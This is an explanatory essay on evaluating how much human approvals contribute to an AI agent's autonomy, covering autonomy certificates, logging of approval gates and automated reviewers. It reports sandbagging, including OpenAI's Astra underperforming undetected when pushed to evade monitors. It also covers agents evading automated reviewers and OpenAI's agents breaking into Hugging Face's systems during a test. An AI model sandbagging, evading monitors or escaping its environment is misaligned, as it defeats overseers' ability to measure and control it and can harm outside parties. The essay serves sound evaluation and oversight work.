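If the approval prompts are on in the first round and nobody answers, the billing agent will stop at the first prompt and fail. That would be a fair result for the deployment claim if customers use the same settings, but it would provide almost no evidence about capability. For the capability claim, the tester should turn the prompts off or have a program approve everything.

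The result also depends on the required success rate and on who approves. In the illustrative figures for the forty-step billing task, the agent succeeds 45% of the time alone, 50% with a typical reviewer and 85% with an expert. If the required rate is 40%, the agent is at level 5. If it is 80%, the agent reaches level 4 with the expert but only level 3 or below with the typical reviewer. A better approver therefore makes the agent look more autonomous, so any published level should come with the required rate and a description of the approver.

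Chance can also change the level. If the required rate is 50% and the tester does only 20 runs, an agent with a true success rate of 45% will pass about 41% of the time.

A more worrying possibility is that a model deliberately does badly when it works alone, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform in tests without detection. A model that sandbagged in the first round and then improved once someone was approving its work would get a lower autonomy level than it should. OpenAI's framework recommends testing in a way that overcomes sandbagging, or assuming a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do.

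The procedure also takes a lot of work, because placing an agent at level 1 requires five rounds and the user has more to do in each successive round. Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the evaluators expect, then giving less help if the agent passes and more if it fails. This saves time, but an evaluator who stops after the agent passes a gated round won't know whether it needed the gate.

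### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues would use these evaluations to issue autonomy certificates. A certificate states the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. To get one, the developer submits a working agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. An outside body, such as METR or a government institute, runs private tests before issuing the certificate. If the developer adds a tool or moves the agent to a new environment, they must renew the certificate.

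A certificate would make it harder for a company to describe the same agent as supervised to regulators and autonomous to customers. But a level 4 certificate for the billing agent would no longer be accurate if a customer turned off the release sign-off, so the certificate should list the permission settings and who can change them.

The certificate should also give the agent's score without help, because a danger threshold depends on what the agent could do, and the certified level describes only how it is supposed to operate. A level 4 agent that passed the first round doesn't need its approver, and anyone relying on that approver for safety would want to know this.

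### Counting the billing agent's gates

The table applies the third rule to the billing example. A gate that counts against the run claim makes it false for that run, and a gate that counts against the deployment claim makes it false for that setup. A gate that counts against the capability claim instead lowers the success rate the tester can credit to the agent alone.

| Gate | What to log | Counts against the run claim if | Counts against the capability claim if | Counts against the deployment claim if |
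|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | The command, the answer, any comment or edit, and who or what answered | The developer refused, edited or commented in a way that affected the result | The agent succeeds less often when a program says yes to everything | Customers usually leave the prompts on |
| Plan approval | The plan before and after review, and any options offered | The developer changed the plan or chose between options | The agent succeeds less often with its own first plan | Customers usually have to accept a plan |
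| Release sign-off | What the developer opened, any changes, and any other runs the developer considered | The developer changed the release or picked it from several | The agent's own first release works less often in a test environment | The usual setup requires it |
| Reserved step, such as a named employee authorising the release | The rule, who imposed it and what the employee did | The employee affected the result | The claim includes this step and the agent can't do it | Most customers have to follow the same rule |

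Nothing in the original afternoon, including its forty-two bare approvals, counts against the run claim. The release sign-off counts against the deployment claim if most customers have such a sign-off.

If the developer mentions the tax module at the nineteenth prompt and the agent goes there, the claim that the agent completed that run autonomously fails. To judge capability, the tester can rerun the task several times from just before that prompt, replying only "yes". If the agent usually finds the module anyway, the comment probably saved time but wasn't needed for the agent to succeed.

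A log can't record everything, but saving both the agent's proposal and the version the reviewer accepted would stop a vendor from reporting a correction as a simple approval.

### When a program gives the approval

An automated approver should count as part of the system under test. If the billing agent comes with a classifier that blocks bad commands, the agent and classifier can complete the task together without a person. The classifier's refusals don't count as human help, even if they prevent a failure. The tester should name the classifier and its version, since replacing it could change the results.

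When a model completes a task with a classifier approving its actions, the success doesn't prove that the model could do the work alone. OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold applies to a model with tools, and someone who stole the model might run it without the classifier. If the threshold is about the model, evaluators should test it with and without the classifier.

They should also check how the agent reacts to a refusal. OpenAI tested this by starting Astra just after its automated reviewer had rejected an action. The model passed if it stopped or looked for a safer route, and failed if it tried a similar command again or exploited a badly configured reviewer. OpenAI reports that Astra never tried to get around the reviewer. An agent that did would have completed the task without human help, but the reviewer would have been useless as a safeguard.

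The software can also refer a decision to a person. When OpenAI's monitor pauses Astra, a Codex user may review the action, but a task running through the API stops. The same pause could therefore count as a human intervention in a Codex test and a failure in an API test. Testers should use the version of the product their claim is about and log every pause that goes to a person for review.

### Actions that can't be undone

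A program that accepts every request would be a terrible approver for a live billing system. If the agent charges ten thousand customers twice, the company can refund the money, but it can't unsend the emails or reverse the overdraft fees.

The company should run the test in a staging environment, a realistic copy of the system with no real customers. The copy needs invented accounts that are as awkward to handle as the real ones, including some that change plan mid-month. Payments and emails should go to dummy services that record them. The tester can then approve the release automatically and check what each invented customer would have paid. If the release is the last step and there is no good copy, the tester can save the agent's proposed release before anyone reviews it and ask experts to judge it.

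Some tests need an environment that the agent can't break out of. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Automatic approval gives such an agent permission to do anything its environment doesn't prevent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the company's current precautions. OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access, isolates them in virtual machines, and has its strongest models try to escape. It also monitors the models, because the incident showed that isolation alone wasn't enough.

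Nobody should test the biological threshold by letting an agent make a dangerous pathogen while a program approves each step. Evaluators would have to use harmless substitutes or test parts of the work separately, and they would still want a person ready to stop the test. That person's presence is a safety measure and shouldn't count against the capability claim, but any correction they have to make to the agent's laboratory work should.

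### Who has to prove it?

Often nobody will have run a comparison. The burden of proof should then fall on whoever benefits from the claim about the approvals.

A vendor that advertises autonomous billing repairs stands to gain if the developer's approvals contributed nothing, so it should have to show this by publishing the logs or running the task with automatic approval. Until then, it can say that the agent completed the repair with human approval, which is true and still quite impressive.

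A developer that wants to keep a model below a danger threshold benefits from a finding that the approvals were essential, so it should have to show that the model fails without them. If it can't, evaluators should assume that the model could complete the task alone. Under Aguirre's proposal, a developer that wants lighter liability likewise has to make the case that its system is safe or limited enough. Feng and colleagues also expect the developer to produce the evidence for an autonomy certificate.

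OpenAI acted on a similar principle with Astra. In August 2026, it disclosed that the model might be at the Critical level, before it had settled the question. It strengthened its safeguards and paused internal work that didn't comply with them, then confirmed the rating on 1 September.

A small company may not be able to afford hundreds of test runs, and OpenAI admits that its extra checks will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work. The standard of proof should therefore depend on the possible harm. A few dozen runs in a staging environment might be enough to support a modest claim about the billing agent. But if a model may be able to break into hospitals or power stations, the cost of testing is a poor reason to assume that it can't do so without a person.

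The same evidence can therefore justify different conclusions, depending on how it is used. If the experts who tested Astra gave it useful hints, OpenAI may have declared the Critical level a little early, which resulted in extra protection. But if a security company used the same assessments to sell Astra as a fully autonomous hacker, its customers would be entitled to ask what hints the experts had given.
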